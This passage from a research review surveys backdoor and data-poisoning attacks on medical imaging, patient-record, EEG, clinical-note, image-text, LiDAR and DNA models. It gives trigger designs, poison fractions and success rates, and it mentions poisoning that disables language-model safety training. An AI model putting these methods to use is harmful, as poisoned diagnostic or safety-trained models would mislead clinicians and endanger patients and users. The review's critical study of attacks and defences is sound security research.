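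The loss of clean accuracy, from 94.3% to 78.7%, is more important. It is too large to be explained by a small test set, and an owner who knew the original figure would notice it. The backdoored networks classified some clean COVID-19 images as other pneumonia, and the researchers suggest that the poisoned training data had moved the boundary between these two similar diseases.

Class size also affects how much of the target class is poisoned. Only 258 of the 6,978 training images showed COVID-19. When COVID-19 was the target, all 698 poisoned images carried that label, so about three quarters of the "COVID-19" examples contained the white square. Poisoning 10% of the training set can therefore mean that most examples of a rare class are poisoned. However, clean accuracy fell furthest when the larger pneumonia class was the target.

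In another version of the attack, the wrong label depended on the image's true class. Triggered normal images received the label "pneumonia", triggered pneumonia images "COVID-19", and triggered COVID-19 images "normal". The network misclassified 86.7% of triggered images and correctly classified 91.3% of clean ones.

The researchers then trained the backdoored networks on 6,980 clean X-rays from the other half of the dataset, as a hospital adapting the model might do. Clean accuracy for the three networks with a single target class rose to between 90.7% and 96.0%, which suggests further training alone had not caused the earlier losses. The reported success rates fell to 80.7% for normal, 60.0% for pneumonia and 73.3% for COVID-19. These rates need correcting because 50 of the images already belonged to the target class. If the network recognised all 50, it misclassified only 71%, 40% and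 60% of the remaining images as the target class.

The backdoor with three different wrong answers stopped working. The published table lists its success rate as 86.7% and its clean accuracy as 11.3%, but the text gives a success rate of about 10%, so the two columns seem to be swapped. If so, the network misclassified triggered images no more often than clean ones (11.3% compared with 13.3%).

Matsuo and Takemoto acknowledged that they had tested only COVID-Net, but they believed that vulnerability to backdoors was "a general property of DNN models" (deep neural networks) because backdoors had worked in various classification tasks. They cited BadNets and Nwadike and colleagues. This evidence supports the word "general" only in a very loose sense, because it comes from digits, road signs and chest X-rays, and all the networks were convolutional.

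### A backdoor from ordinary photographs

Hospitals that adapt a ready-made network often choose one trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. *Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Transfer Learning from Natural Images* (2022), a follow-up from the same department, describes what happens when that network already has a backdoor.

The researchers further trained each of ten pre-trained networks on 100,000 ImageNet photographs. They had put a white square, five pixels wide, on 10,000 of these and usually relabelled them "tench", a kind of fish. The networks then gave the false label to about 95% of photographs with the square. The researchers next retrained all the networks' layers on 1,800 clean chest X-rays, half of them showing pneumonia. They did the same for aerial photographs and two tasks involving faces.

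InceptionV3 and DenseNet-121, two of the ten networks, still had high attack success rates in all four tasks. This result is stronger than the BadNets result for Swedish road signs, because Gu and colleagues had left the early layers unchanged. But the attacker could no longer choose the predicted class, because the original target class, a fish, does not exist in an X-ray classifier. The researchers calculated success for whichever class the trigger favoured, so a trigger with no effect would score about 50% when two classes are equally common.

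VGG-16, VGG-19 and MobileNet scored close to that baseline. The researchers attribute this to size, arguing that larger networks have spare capacity that retraining leaves unchanged. This fits MobileNet, which is small. But VGG-16 has about 138 million weights, more than five times as many as ResNet-50, so the number of weights cannot explain the result. The two VGG networks had also lost accuracy on ordinary photographs when the researchers planted the backdoor, while the others largely had not. How these networks train may therefore matter more than their size.

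### Fewer poisoned scans

Most of these experiments used 10% poison or more, partly out of habit. Nikulins and colleagues tested noise patterns and physical objects as triggers on skin images and brain scans. They chose 10% because earlier work had shown that it was enough, but an attacker may need far less.

Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, tried smaller amounts to test detection tools. A small convolutional network classified chest X-rays, reduced to 28 × 28 pixels, as normal or pneumonia. The trigger was a white 3 × 3 square near the lower right corner, and the target class was "normal", so the backdoor would hide pneumonia. Each result is an average over five training runs.

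| Poison fraction | Poison count | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 86.6% | 2.9% |
| 1% | about 47 | 86.9% | 98.9% |
| 5% | about 235 | 86.2% | 99.9% |
| 10% | about 471 | 75.6% | 100.0% |

The training set contained only 4,708 images, so poisoning about 47 X-rays (1%) was enough for the attack to work. When 10% of the images were poisoned, clean accuracy had a standard deviation of 16 percentage points across runs. In such a small dataset, poisoning more images did little to improve the attack and made it easier to notice.

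This is the best evidence here that adding a backdoor to a medical classifier can take little effort, but the images were very small. The white square spanned about a ninth of their width, equivalent to more than 100 pixels on a scan 1,000 pixels wide. The network was also trained without data augmentation, which tends to help the attacker. Tamang is the sole author of this preprint, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with full-size X-rays.

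A January 2026 review, *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, claims that backdooring an image classifier takes about 200 to 400 poisoned examples whether it trains on 10,000 images or a million. Its explanation is that 250 examples seen over three to five epochs give the network 750 to 1,250 exposures to the trigger. Tamang's attack worked with 47 images, or about 470 exposures over ten epochs, so fewer can be enough. None of the medical experiments held the number of poisoned images fixed while adding clean scans. If the trigger were a common hospital marker, the attack might well need more poisoned images as the archive grew, as with ordinary sunglasses on faces.

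Other recent work extends the attacks to different kinds of models. *Birds look like cars* (2025) reports backdoors in PIP-Net, a network that explains its answers by showing which parts of the image resemble patterns it has learned. The tasks were to tell malignant from benign skin lesions and abnormal from normal bone X-rays. With several triggers in different places, the success rate was about 85%, but any change in the prediction counted as a success, which is a looser standard than reaching a chosen target class. *BAPLe* attacks a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that others adapt to their own tasks. It reports a success rate above 90% on tissue slides with eight of 288 samples poisoned.

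### Which results can be compared

The main results for models trained for one task are these. The figures for Nwadike and colleagues are again maxima over epochs.

| Study and task | Poison fraction | Clean performance without backdoor | Clean performance with backdoor | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nwadike and colleagues: 14 diseases on chest X-rays, 3 × 3 square | 40% | AUROC 0.846 | AUROC 0.851 | 99.9% |
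| Feng and colleagues: skin, white patch | 10% | 86.2% accuracy | 86.1% accuracy | 99.9% |
| Feng and colleagues: skin, altered amplitudes | 10% | 86.2% accuracy | 85.4% accuracy | 99.5% |
| Feng and colleagues: kidney tumours, altered amplitudes | 30% | 56.2% overlap | 54.5% overlap | 71.4% of tumour pixels |
| Feng and colleagues: endoscopy, altered amplitudes | 20% | 19.4% average precision | 19.5% average precision | 16.6% of boxes |
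| Matsuo and Takemoto: chest X-rays, COVID-19 as target | 10% | 94.3% accuracy | 87.3% accuracy | 100.0% |
| Tamang: small chest X-rays | 1% | 86.6% accuracy | 86.9% accuracy | 98.9% |

Comparisons are safest within a study. Feng and colleagues tested four triggers on skin images with the same data, network and poison fraction, and the success rates were similar, so the type of trigger hardly mattered there. Their three tasks can't be compared in the same way, because the poison fraction, the network and the definition of success all changed. The attack did worst on endoscopy and kidney scans even though the poison fractions were larger, so too little poison is unlikely to be the reason.

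The skin and COVID-19 experiments both used a small pale square as the trigger and poisoned 10% of the training images. Clean accuracy barely changed in the skin experiment but fell by about 6 to 16 percentage points in the COVID-19 experiment, depending on the target class. The skin network learned its task and the trigger together, whereas Matsuo and Takemoto added the trigger to an already trained network using half the original dataset. Either this difference or the similarity of the two lung diseases could explain the larger drop in accuracy.

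The 99.9% reported by Nwadike and colleagues is not directly comparable with the other classification results. Their network could report the target disease alongside others, and a probability of 0.6 for that disease counted as success, whereas in the other classifiers the target class had to score higher than every alternative.

Only Tamang ran the same attack with the same network design on scans and on ordinary photographs. At 1% poison, the success rate was 98.9% on the X-rays and 91.7% on CIFAR-10, even though the X-ray set had only about 47 poisoned images and CIFAR-10 had 500. This fits the idea that a solid trigger easily overrides faint signs of disease, but the X-ray task had two classes and CIFAR-10 has ten. With two classes, the target class has only one competitor, which may explain some or all of the difference.

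## Backdoors in patient-record models and adapted medical models

The medical attacks described so far all altered images. Hospitals also hold tables of measurements, written notes and recorded signals, and many now adapt a large pretrained model instead of training their own. An attacker can't add a painted square to a table of measurements as they could to an image, and poisoned data can change fewer of a model's parameters when its owner trains only a small part of it.

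### What a missing measurement tells a model

*Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models* (Joe, Park and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on models that predict whether an intensive-care patient will die in hospital. The data came from MIMIC-III, a large public collection of records from one American hospital. Each example is a table of a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care, with one row per hour and 17 columns for measurements such as blood pressure and responsiveness. On average, 57% of the cells are empty, because staff take measurements at irregular times and cannot record everything in an emergency.

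A model needs a number in every cell, so trainers fill each empty cell with the patient's last recorded value or, if there is none, a standard value, such as 59 for diastolic blood pressure. The model can't distinguish a measured 59 from a filled-in one. Trainers therefore often add a second table of the same size, called a mask, which has a 1 for each measured cell and a 0 for each filled-in one.

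The mask improves predictions because a model can use the gaps in a patient's measurements as a clue to how ill the patient is. A nurse who checks a patient's responsiveness every hour is probably worried about it, while a stable patient may go much longer without a check.

### A pattern of gaps as the trigger

The attacker picks one mask as the trigger. To add it to a record, the attacker deletes the measurements where the mask has a 0. Where the mask has a 1 but staff measured nothing, the attacker enters the value that the filling rule would have supplied. The attacker doesn't need to know what the measurements mean. The attacker then gives the altered record a false label and returns it to the training set in its original format.

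A random mask would look suspicious because real records have typical patterns of gaps. So Joe and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress real masks into short lists of numbers and rebuild them. The trained network can then turn random numbers into new masks that resemble real ones. In 45% of comparisons, a generated mask and a real one were more alike than the median pair of real masks. But this comparison does not measure the repetition left when an attacker puts the same mask on dozens of records.

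The experiments covered a linear model, a plain neural network and two recurrent networks (LSTM and GRU), which process the hourly data in order. With 0.4% of the training set poisoned, the attack succeeded 98% of the time against the linear model. The full dataset for this task has 21,139 hospital stays, so at most about 85 records were poisoned.

Success rates can mislead here because few patients die. A model that always predicted survival would give an attack meant to hide deaths a 100% success rate. Joe and colleagues therefore also measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which shows how well a model ranks the patients who died above those who survived. Guessing would score 0.115, the share of test patients who died. With 2% of the training set poisoned, all four models scored below that on test sets with the trigger. In the version of the attack that raised false alarms,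 the models tended to rate survivors with the trigger as more likely to die than patients who died. On clean records, the score fell by only about 0.01 on average.

An attacker who wants to hide deaths must relabel some of them as survivals, but deaths make up only 13.5% of the training set. Poisoning 5% of the set means relabeling more than a third of the deaths, and performance on clean records dropped at that level.

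The attack can also target one group of patients. When Joe and colleagues poisoned only the records of people over 80 kg, the trigger affected lighter patients too. They largely confined its effect to the heavier group by also adding the trigger to some lighter patients' records while keeping the correct labels, which increased the share of data they altered.

In an earlier attack on the same task, Joe, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks*, made small changes to the measurements and left the missing values alone. To look realistic, the changes followed each measurement's normal variation over time, so a patient's height stayed almost constant while blood pressure could move. This attack succeeded about 97% of the time with 5% of the training data poisoned. Against the linear model, it needed 3% to match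 the mask's results at 0.4%. The 2021 attack could change only cells that contained a measurement, so each patient's record held a different part of the trigger. The mask is complete and identical in every poisoned record, which should help the poisoned examples reinforce one another during training.

The vulnerability does not depend on masks. *SoK* (2024), a review of security risks in healthcare AI that includes new experiments, reports a 94% success rate against logistic regression on MIMIC-III with 1% of the training data poisoned, also by changing measurements. These attacks enter through the training data, so they support the claim that backdoors are general. They also show again that a model need not be deep to be vulnerable. To use any of them, though, an attacker must edit the chosen patient's record before the model processes it.

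### Heartbeats, brain signals and clinical notes

The *SoK* experiments also tested a 13-layer convolutional network that sorted 8,528 heart recordings into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, other rhythms and noise. The trigger was a short wave covering 2% of the recording, and the target class was atrial fibrillation. With 5% poison, the attack succeeded 97.7% of the time, and clean accuracy fell from 85.1% to 83.1%. With 1% poison, it never succeeded. That would be at most 85 poisoned recordings, and the mask attack succeeded with about that many patient records, so a number of poisoned examples that is enough for one kind of data is not always enough for another.

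The attack was much weaker in federated learning with 100 simulated participants. When half of them each poisoned 10% of their data, it succeeded only 17% of the time. If all participants held equal amounts of data, 5% of the total was poisoned, the same fraction that gave a 97.7% success rate in ordinary training. The server averages the participants' updates, which may have diluted the trigger's effect. But the federated network was also less accurate without any poison, at 70.2%, so it may have learned less overall.

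Meng, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces Are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks*, attacked models that read electrical signals from the scalp. Such models let people operate a speller or a wheelchair without moving. The trigger was a series of brief electrical pulses resembling common interference. The attacker contributed recordings from one extra person, equal to about 10% of the training set. The next table gives results for medium-strength pulses.

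| Task and model | Clean accuracy, without and with poison | Attack success rate, without and with poison |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a speller's error, neural network | 65.5%, 65.5% | 5.2%, 76.8% |
| Noticing a speller's error, linear model | 64.8%, 66.5% | 6.0%, 87.1% |
| Imagined hand or foot movement, neural network | 63.0%, 61.7% | 2.3%, 56.3% |
| Imagined hand or foot movement, linear model | 54.2%, 50.4% | 0.8%, 20.3% |
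| Reacting to a chosen picture, neural network | 66.7%, 66.4% | 0.7%, 97.6% |
| Reacting to a chosen picture, linear model | 63.8%, 60.2% | 6.6%, 99.0% |

The linear model for imagined movements had a clean accuracy of 50.4%, which is no better than guessing because the task has two equally common classes. Meng and colleagues describe this model as more resilient, but a model that has hardly learned the task provides little evidence about resistance to backdoors. The pulses worked even when they started at a random moment, so the attacker does not need to know when a recording begins.

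On the picture task, with 1% of the recordings poisoned (about 58), the attack succeeded against the neural network about 80% of the time. On the other two tasks, poisoning 6%, or between 100 and 130 recordings, gave a success rate of about 60%. An attacker who can choose which recordings to poison does better. *Active Poisoning* (2024) poisoned 5% of the recordings and found that choosing them, instead of picking at random, raised the attack's average success rate on one network from 77% to 91%.

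*Adversarial Filtering Based Evasion and Backdoor Attacks to EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024) compares large training sets pooled from several people with small ones from a single person. With 5% of the training examples poisoned in both, the attack was less successful on the small sets, which the researchers attribute to the smaller amount of data. This is further evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters as well as the fraction, although the difference could also come from using one person's signals instead of several people's.

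The evidence from clinical notes is less direct. In *BadCLM*, Lyu, Bi and colleagues (2024) used four versions of BERT, a language model that its users adapt to particular tasks, to predict deaths from the notes in MIMIC-III. The trigger was a short meaningless string such as "mn" or "cf". It worked 88% to 91% of the time, while the AUROC on clean notes stayed within 0.03 of its original value. But the attacker also changed the training objective to make parts of the network focus on the trigger. A dishonest supplier could do this, but the results do not show what poisoned notes alone would do.

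### Models that match images with descriptions

Large medical models often combine images and text. MedCLIP, which learned from chest X-rays and radiology notes, consists of two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and another that does the same for text. Training makes the two lists similar when the image and the text belong together. To classify an X-ray x, the owner writes a description t_i of each class, such as "a chest X-ray showing pneumonia", and chooses the closest:

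$$\hat y=\arg\max_i\ \operatorname{sim}\big(f_I(x),\,f_T(t_i)\big)$$

Here f_I and f_T are the image and text networks, and sim is the cosine of the angle between their lists. The owner can therefore classify new diseases by writing descriptions of them, without further training.

MedCLIP's training pairs an X-ray with any note that has the same diagnosis, even if the note describes a different patient. In *Backdoor Attack on Unpaired Medical Image-Text Foundation Models*, Jin, Huang and colleagues (2024) reasoned that one false label would then link an image to many wrong notes. They added a trigger to some X-rays, gave them false labels and trained MedCLIP further with its normal procedure. The trigger was either a patch covering 2% of the image or a change to its broad shading, as in FIBA. They tested MedCLIP with both a convolutional image network and a vision transformer.

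| Task and trigger | Success, convolutional network | Success, transformer |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, white patch | 98.2% | 98.0% |
| COVID-19, altered shading | 91.0% | 100.0% |
| Pneumonia, black patch | 50.8% | 34.4% |
| Pneumonia, altered shading | 91.6% | 99.9% |

The transformer was as easy to attack as the convolutional network in three of the four cases, as expected from the argument about shared gradients. The black patch worked poorly on both. With only two classes and a clean accuracy of about 75%, a model without a backdoor would already put about a quarter of the images in the wrong class. Jin and colleagues placed the patch where it blended into its surroundings. Clean X-rays that are dark in the same corner would weaken the link the model learns between the patch and the attacker's chosen class, just as photographs of people in ordinary sunglasses might weaken a sunglasses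 trigger.

It is unclear how much poisoned data this took. Jin and colleagues give the share as 0.05%, 0.5% and 5% in different parts of the paper, but their list of settings shows proportions from 0.05 to 0.2. The true figures are probably 5% to 20%, with the COVID-19 patch needing the most. Jin and colleagues raised the share until the attack worked, which an outsider who cannot see the result could not do.

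In a second version, the attacker first tampers with MedCLIP itself so that it produces different lists of numbers for images with the trigger than for clean images. The same poisoning then succeeded more than 99% of the time in every case except the pneumonia patch, where the rates rose to only 63.2% and 47.3%. This version requires the victim to accept a model from the attacker, so it is weaker evidence that outside data are dangerous.

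### A backdoor in a learned prompt

The wording of a class description affects how well an image-text model works. Prompt learning replaces the search for good wording with training. The model's owner puts a short series of adjustable numbers, called the prompt, in front of each class name and trains only those numbers. Training can take as few as 32 images per class, which suits hospitals with little labelled data.

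The attack in *BAPLe* assumes that a hospital sends some images to a company and gets back a prompt. A dishonest company trains the prompt p together with a faint noise pattern δ:

$$\min_{p,\,\delta}\ \sum_{\text{clean}} L\big(f(x;p),\,y\big)+\sum_{\text{poisoned}} L\big(f(x+\delta;p),\,y_{\text{target}}\big)$$

The company can change each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and it also adds a small visible patch. The researchers attacked four models: MedCLIP and BioMedCLIP on three sets of chest X-rays, and PLIP and QuiltNet on three sets of tissue slides. They state that 5% of the images were poisoned, but their example of eight out of 288 is 2.8%. The difference matters little, because on those slides the attack succeeded 95.2% of the time with 3% of the images poisoned and 99.9% with 5%.

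Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack in *BAPLe++*, with success rates from 82% to 100% across the twelve combinations of model and dataset. Accuracy on clean inputs was usually close to that of a prompt without the backdoor, but MedCLIP's accuracy on one set of X-rays fell from 58.5% to 47.2%.

They then moved the prompt and the noise to a different model without retraining. The success rate of a backdoor made for MedCLIP fell by less than 10 percentage points on BioMedCLIP, but one made for BioMedCLIP became much weaker on MedCLIP. Transfer between the two tissue models depended on the dataset. The backdoor carried over best on DigestPath, a set of slides from the digestive system, but there the transferred prompt also substantially reduced clean accuracy, so an owner would have reason to reject the prompt.

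The proposed defence, DePLe, trains a new prompt on a few clean images and pushes its class descriptions away from those of the suspect prompt. This cut the attack's average success rate from 96% to 40%. The lowest rate with the defence was 5%, for MedCLIP on COVID-19, and the highest was 67%, for QuiltNet on slides of colon tissue. Accuracy on clean images rose in nine of the twelve cases and fell by at most 6 percentage points in the others.

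The attack's remaining success is hard to explain as a backdoor, because the new prompt was trained only on clean images and nobody had altered the frozen model. Yet QuiltNet with the new prompt classified 96% of clean colon slides correctly and still assigned the attacker's chosen class to two thirds of the slides with the trigger. The most likely explanation is that the noise, which the attacker had tuned to this model, also works as a universal adversarial pattern. If so, part of BAPLe's high success rate comes from a weakness in the untampered image network rather than from a backdoor in the prompt.

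### Whether a frozen base protects the owner

The *BAPLe* experiments also included three triggers that the attacker fixes in advance: a patch, a slight warping and altered shading. The researchers tested each trigger when training the whole model and when training only the prompt, using 32 images per class and a 5% poisoning rate. For each model, the first two columns of figures below give the published success rates averaged over the three triggers and three datasets. The last column gives the average for BAPLe's learned trigger, as measured by Khan and colleagues.

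| Model | Fixed triggers, whole model trained | Fixed triggers, only prompt trained | Learned trigger, only prompt trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | 58% | 38% | 99% |
| BioMedCLIP | 75% | 74% | 100% |
| PLIP | 64% | 52% | 97% |
| QuiltNet | 60% | 43% | 89% |

Freezing the base lowered the success rate in 29 of the 36 comparisons. The largest drop, from 83.9% to 15.1%, was for the patch on QuiltNet's colon slides. That attack had almost completely failed, since a model with no backdoor could score up to 11% when results are averaged over nine possible target classes. The prompt cannot link a trigger to the target class when the frozen image network hardly responds to that trigger.

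BioMedCLIP is the exception. With its base frozen, the patch worked 94% to 100% of the time, more often than when the researchers trained the whole model. Its image network probably already responded strongly to the patch, much as VGG-Face's frozen layers did to random noise but not to faint sunglasses. A frozen base therefore protects against only some triggers, and the owner cannot tell in advance which ones. The training sets in this comparison were also very small, and even training the whole model on them often failed to produce a reliable backdoor.

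Freezing the base therefore reduces the risk from poisoned outside data on average. It does not protect against a dishonest company that supplies the prompt, and it would preserve any backdoor already in the base, which retraining the whole model might weaken. An outsider could also download a public base model, tune a trigger to it and contribute images carrying that trigger to the owner's training set. This would give the outsider the strength of a learned trigger without control over the training. The BAPLe experiments do not show whether this attack would work when an honest owner trains the prompt, because the trigger and the prompt were always trained together.

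## Other kinds of data and the case for generalising

Researchers have also planted backdoors in models that handle speech, software, radio signals and three-dimensional scans. By 2020, Gao and colleagues had also listed attacks on computer-aided design tools, models of graphs (networks of linked items) and programs that play games. These examples show that attacks have succeeded at least once on each kind of data. Judging whether a new task is also vulnerable requires knowing what the successful attacks had in common and how often attacks fail.

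### A trigger made of points in space

A LiDAR sensor measures distances with laser pulses and returns a point cloud, an unordered list of positions in space. Robots and self-driving cars use these sensors to recognise objects. A point cloud has no fixed grid of pixels, so it is a useful test of whether backdoors depend on how networks process images.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LidarFooler*, attacked networks that tell chairs, tables and other objects apart. Their trigger is a few small clusters of extra points close to the object. In the real world, these are small spheres placed on it. The attacker adds falsely labelled examples to a public dataset without knowing which network the owner will train. To position the clusters, the attacker trains a stand-in network on clean data and moves the cluster centres so as to minimise

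$$L_{\text{class}}+\lambda_1 L_{\text{shape}}+\lambda_2 L_{\text{spread}}$$

Here L_class falls as the stand-in becomes more confident in the target class, L_shape grows as the added points move away from the object, and L_spread grows as the clusters move closer together. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between these terms. The attacker then rotates, thins, distorts and partly hides the poisoned examples to imitate what a real sensor might record.

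Across three public collections of digital shapes and four network designs, the attack succeeded 93% of the time on average, with a clean accuracy of 92%. Two older attacks that also add points did slightly better, at 95% and 96%. The new attack was designed for real sensors, and in scans from a real LiDAR, mostly of chairs, it succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 43% for an older attack called IRBA. However, one of the four networks poisoned with IRBA classified only 28% of clean scans correctly. Without that network, the success rates are 86% and 53%.

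The attacker tunes the trigger to push a clean network towards the target class, so the trigger might work without any poisoning, as the noise in BAPLe may have done. Wang and colleagues tested this on networks trained without poisoned data, where the spheres produced the target class only 8% of the time. On the backdoored networks, the same spheres in other positions did so 9% of the time. The poisoning therefore accounts for nearly all of the effect, and the backdoored networks learned the arrangement of the spheres as well as their presence.

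The study is weaker evidence that such attacks take little effort. Wang and colleagues tried poison fractions from 5% to 20% and found that success generally rose between 5% and 10%, but they don't say which fraction they used for their main results. They tested distances only from 6.1 to 7.3 metres.

### Text, malware and network traffic

The widest range of backdoored models comes from TrojAI, the United States government programme mentioned earlier. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes a series of contests in which a test team built sets of clean and backdoored models and other teams wrote programs to tell them apart. The contests began with image classifiers in 2020. Later ones used models that classify text as favourable or unfavourable, pick out names, answer questions, detect malicious PDF files or spot the network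 traffic through which an intruder controls infected computers.

The test team trained these models itself because it needed backdoors to test the detectors on. The models show that backdoors can be planted in networks that take very different inputs, but not what an outsider could achieve by contributing a few altered files. The patient records described above give stronger evidence on that point, as do Peinemann and colleagues' experiments on spam and phishing websites, where a single poisoned example was enough to plant a backdoor.

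The contests also showed that detection methods that work on one kind of data often fail on another. Teams had to do a lot of work to adapt their programs, which Reese and colleagues attribute to differences in the data and model structure. Backdoors may therefore occur in all these models but leave different traces in each.

The amount of poisoned data an attack needs can vary widely even within one kind of data. Reese and colleagues cite work on language models in which altering 0.001% of the pretraining text was enough to plant a backdoor that makes the model useless when triggered, while some other attack goals required 0.1%. To plant a trigger that switches off a model's safety training, attackers had to falsify about 5% of the human ratings used in that training. These percentages are of different datasets, so the last attack does not necessarily take 5,000 times as much work as the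 first.

### DNA models and a trigger that failed

Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Poisoning the Genome*, studied models that continue a sequence of DNA letters, much as a language model continues a text. These models generate sequences instead of choosing among classes, so the results are not direct evidence about classifiers. The study is relevant here because one attack failed and the researchers investigated why.

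Each poisoned example was a stretch of real DNA with a short trigger inserted, followed by a fixed sequence such as a thousand repeats of the letter A. Two of the three triggers were based on sequences with known functions in cells (the TATA box and the CTCF site), and the third occurred nowhere in the training data. The two models trained were a small version of Evo 2, which reads DNA one letter at a time, and GENERator, which reads it in blocks of six letters.

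Five of the six combinations of model and trigger produced a working backdoor. None worked below about 0.35% poison, and by 1% the trigger nearly always produced the attacker's sequence. The researchers raised the amount of poison as training went on, so it isn't possible to separate the effect of the poisoned fraction from that of the number of poisoned examples or the training time.

The exception was the TATA box trigger in GENERator, which failed even at a 2% poisoning rate, although nearly the same trigger had worked in Evo 2. When split into blocks of six bases, the GENERator trigger ends in ATATAT, the third most common block in the training data.

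| Trigger in GENERator | Length in blocks | Poisoned examples per 10,000 occurrences of its last block | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TATA box | 2 | 9 | never worked |
| CTCF site | 3 | 45 | above 95% from 0.85% poison |
| Artificial sequence | 4 | 39 | above 95% by 1% poison |

The model was trained on about 27,000 poisoned examples in which the attacker's sequence followed ATATAT, and on about 31 million ordinary occurrences of ATATAT with their usual continuations. The ordinary occurrences diluted the poisoned ones, as in the earlier calculation but on a large scale. The failed attack used more than 100 times as many poisoned examples as the 250 documents that backdoored Souly and colleagues' language models, so a large poison count does not guarantee success either.

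The researchers had removed the exact pair of blocks that formed the trigger from the clean data, so the model could have learned an exception for the pair, but it did not. They explain this by showing that a clean model's prediction after the trigger depends mostly on the last block. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on a single failure, and the TATA box was also the shortest of the three triggers. Whether a trigger is rare also depends on how the model splits its input, since a motif that is distinctive letter by letter can be very hard to distinguish in blocks of six.

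### Why a new task should be vulnerable

The case for expecting backdoors on an untried task does not have to rest on counting past successes. It can start from the fact that training makes no use of what the labels mean. Suppose someone renames the classes, so that every "bird" becomes "truck" and the other names change places too. If π is the renaming and P moves the network's scores to match, the usual penalties satisfy

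$$\sum_i L\big(Pf_\theta(x_i),\,\pi(y_i)\big)=\sum_i L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Reordering the labels reorders a network's outputs but otherwise leaves the search for good weights unchanged. A false example labelled "malignant" or "malware" is no harder for the network to learn than one labelled "bird". The attack using missing measurements in patient records showed that the attacker doesn't need to understand the task.

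What an attack does need is the following:

- Someone outside can alter or add some of the training data.
- The learner picks up a pattern that consistently predicts a label, even if the pattern appears in few examples.
- The trigger, in the form in which the model receives it, is rare in clean data.
- The attacker can put the trigger into an input when the model is in use.

If all four conditions hold, the mechanism described earlier predicts a backdoor. The poisoned examples reinforce one another, clean examples hardly oppose them, and the capacity theorems establish when a learner has room for the extra rule. None of this reasoning is specific to images. But it applies only to the extent that each condition holds, which depends on the data, equipment and people involved.

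In malware detection, an attacker can often both poison the training data and put a trigger in the files being classified. Whoever writes a malicious file controls its contents, so they can include a trigger. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, note that many organisations build training sets from the emails they receive and the files that users upload. An attacker could then use the same channel to poison the training data and later deliver the trigger.

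### Two ways the argument can break down

In the LiDAR experiments, ordinary processing could remove a trigger. An older attack called PointBA-O, which uses a rotation of the whole object as its trigger, normally succeeded 90% of the time against one of the networks. When Wang and colleagues rotated the point clouds by 90 degrees, its success rate fell to 10%, while clean accuracy stayed at 90%. A system that rotates its inputs can therefore defeat this attack even if the rotation wasn't meant as a defence. Filtering out stray points had a smaller effect on the two older attacks that add points, lowering their success rates from 97% to 67% and from 94% to 62%. An attacker who knows about the processing can choose a different trigger, and the distributed spheres still worked 85% of the time after the filtering.

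The argument also fails if the attacker cannot alter the input. Suppose a hospital laboratory reads a patient's DNA from a blood sample and passes the sequence straight to a classifier. An attacker might have planted a backdoor by poisoning the public database used to train the classifier, but he could not use it because he cannot insert the 19-letter trigger into the patient's genome.

Even here, a trigger might appear in the input without the attacker putting it there. Koilakos and colleagues found that a trigger with one random letter changed still worked 26% to 86% of the time, depending on the model and the trigger, so natural variants of a sequence could set off a backdoor in people the attacker has never met. He would then cause errors at random instead of choosing his victims. Reese and colleagues describe a more deliberate version for images, in which the attacker falsifies the labels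 of unaltered pictures that already contain some feature, such as a red car. This attack needs no access to the input, but the feature will usually appear in correctly labelled pictures too, and those weaken the backdoor.

### What the published attacks leave out

It is harder to judge how often a new task will meet the conditions, because researchers seldom publish failed attacks. Several failures in this account are known only because they were reported alongside successes. The TATA box failed in a study where five other combinations worked, and Feng and colleagues' endoscopy attack appeared alongside a nearly perfect one on skin images. Someone who tried a single task and failed would probably have tried something else rather than publish the result. The number of successful tasks is therefore not enough to estimate how often attacks succeed, because the number of failures is unknown.

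The successes are also less independent than they look. Many of the experiments described so far used photographs from CIFAR-10, and four attacks on patient data all used MIMIC-III, the records of one American hospital. Researchers also reuse one another's code and settings.

Researchers show the same habit in choosing poison fractions. Abad and colleagues (2023) collected the settings of 19 earlier attacks on image classifiers, with fractions from 0.5% to 50%. Of the 18 attacks with a stated fraction, 11 were tested at exactly 10% and only four at 1% or less. Nwadike and colleagues' 40% was therefore high but not exceptional. Most of these figures are the fractions researchers chose to test, not the smallest that would have worked.

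Backdoor attacks have worked on point clouds and tables of blood pressures, so they do not depend on convolution, the grid of pixels or the smooth surfaces of photographs. More experiments on CIFAR-10 could not have shown this, and it holds even though nobody knows how many other attempts failed. These successes do not establish how likely an attack is to work on the next task or how much poisoned data it would need. To estimate those, researchers have to fix the conditions in advance and report every result.

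### Eleven thousand networks

Abad and colleagues ran the largest such test of simple triggers, with about 11,000 backdoored networks by their count. They took four networks already trained on everyday photographs and adapted them to handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They poisoned 0.5% to 2% of each training set by adding a trigger and a false label to each chosen image. The trigger was a black, white or green square, 4% to 8% of the picture's width, in one of five positions. They repeated every combination five times.

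Clean accuracy usually fell by less than one percentage point, but the attack success rate varied widely. With a poison fraction of 1% and a black square on CIFAR-10, enlarging the square from 6% to 8% of the image's width raised the success rate on one network from 40% to over 90%. Across the experiments, the size of the square mattered more than the poison fraction. No position or colour was best everywhere. On TinyImageNet, squares in the middle worked and squares in the corners mostly failed, but on the other two datasets small squares usually did worse in the middle.

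Black squares in the corners of the digit images mostly failed as triggers, as the researchers had expected, whereas white ones worked. The corners of those images are black anyway, so this is another case of a trigger that clean data already contain.

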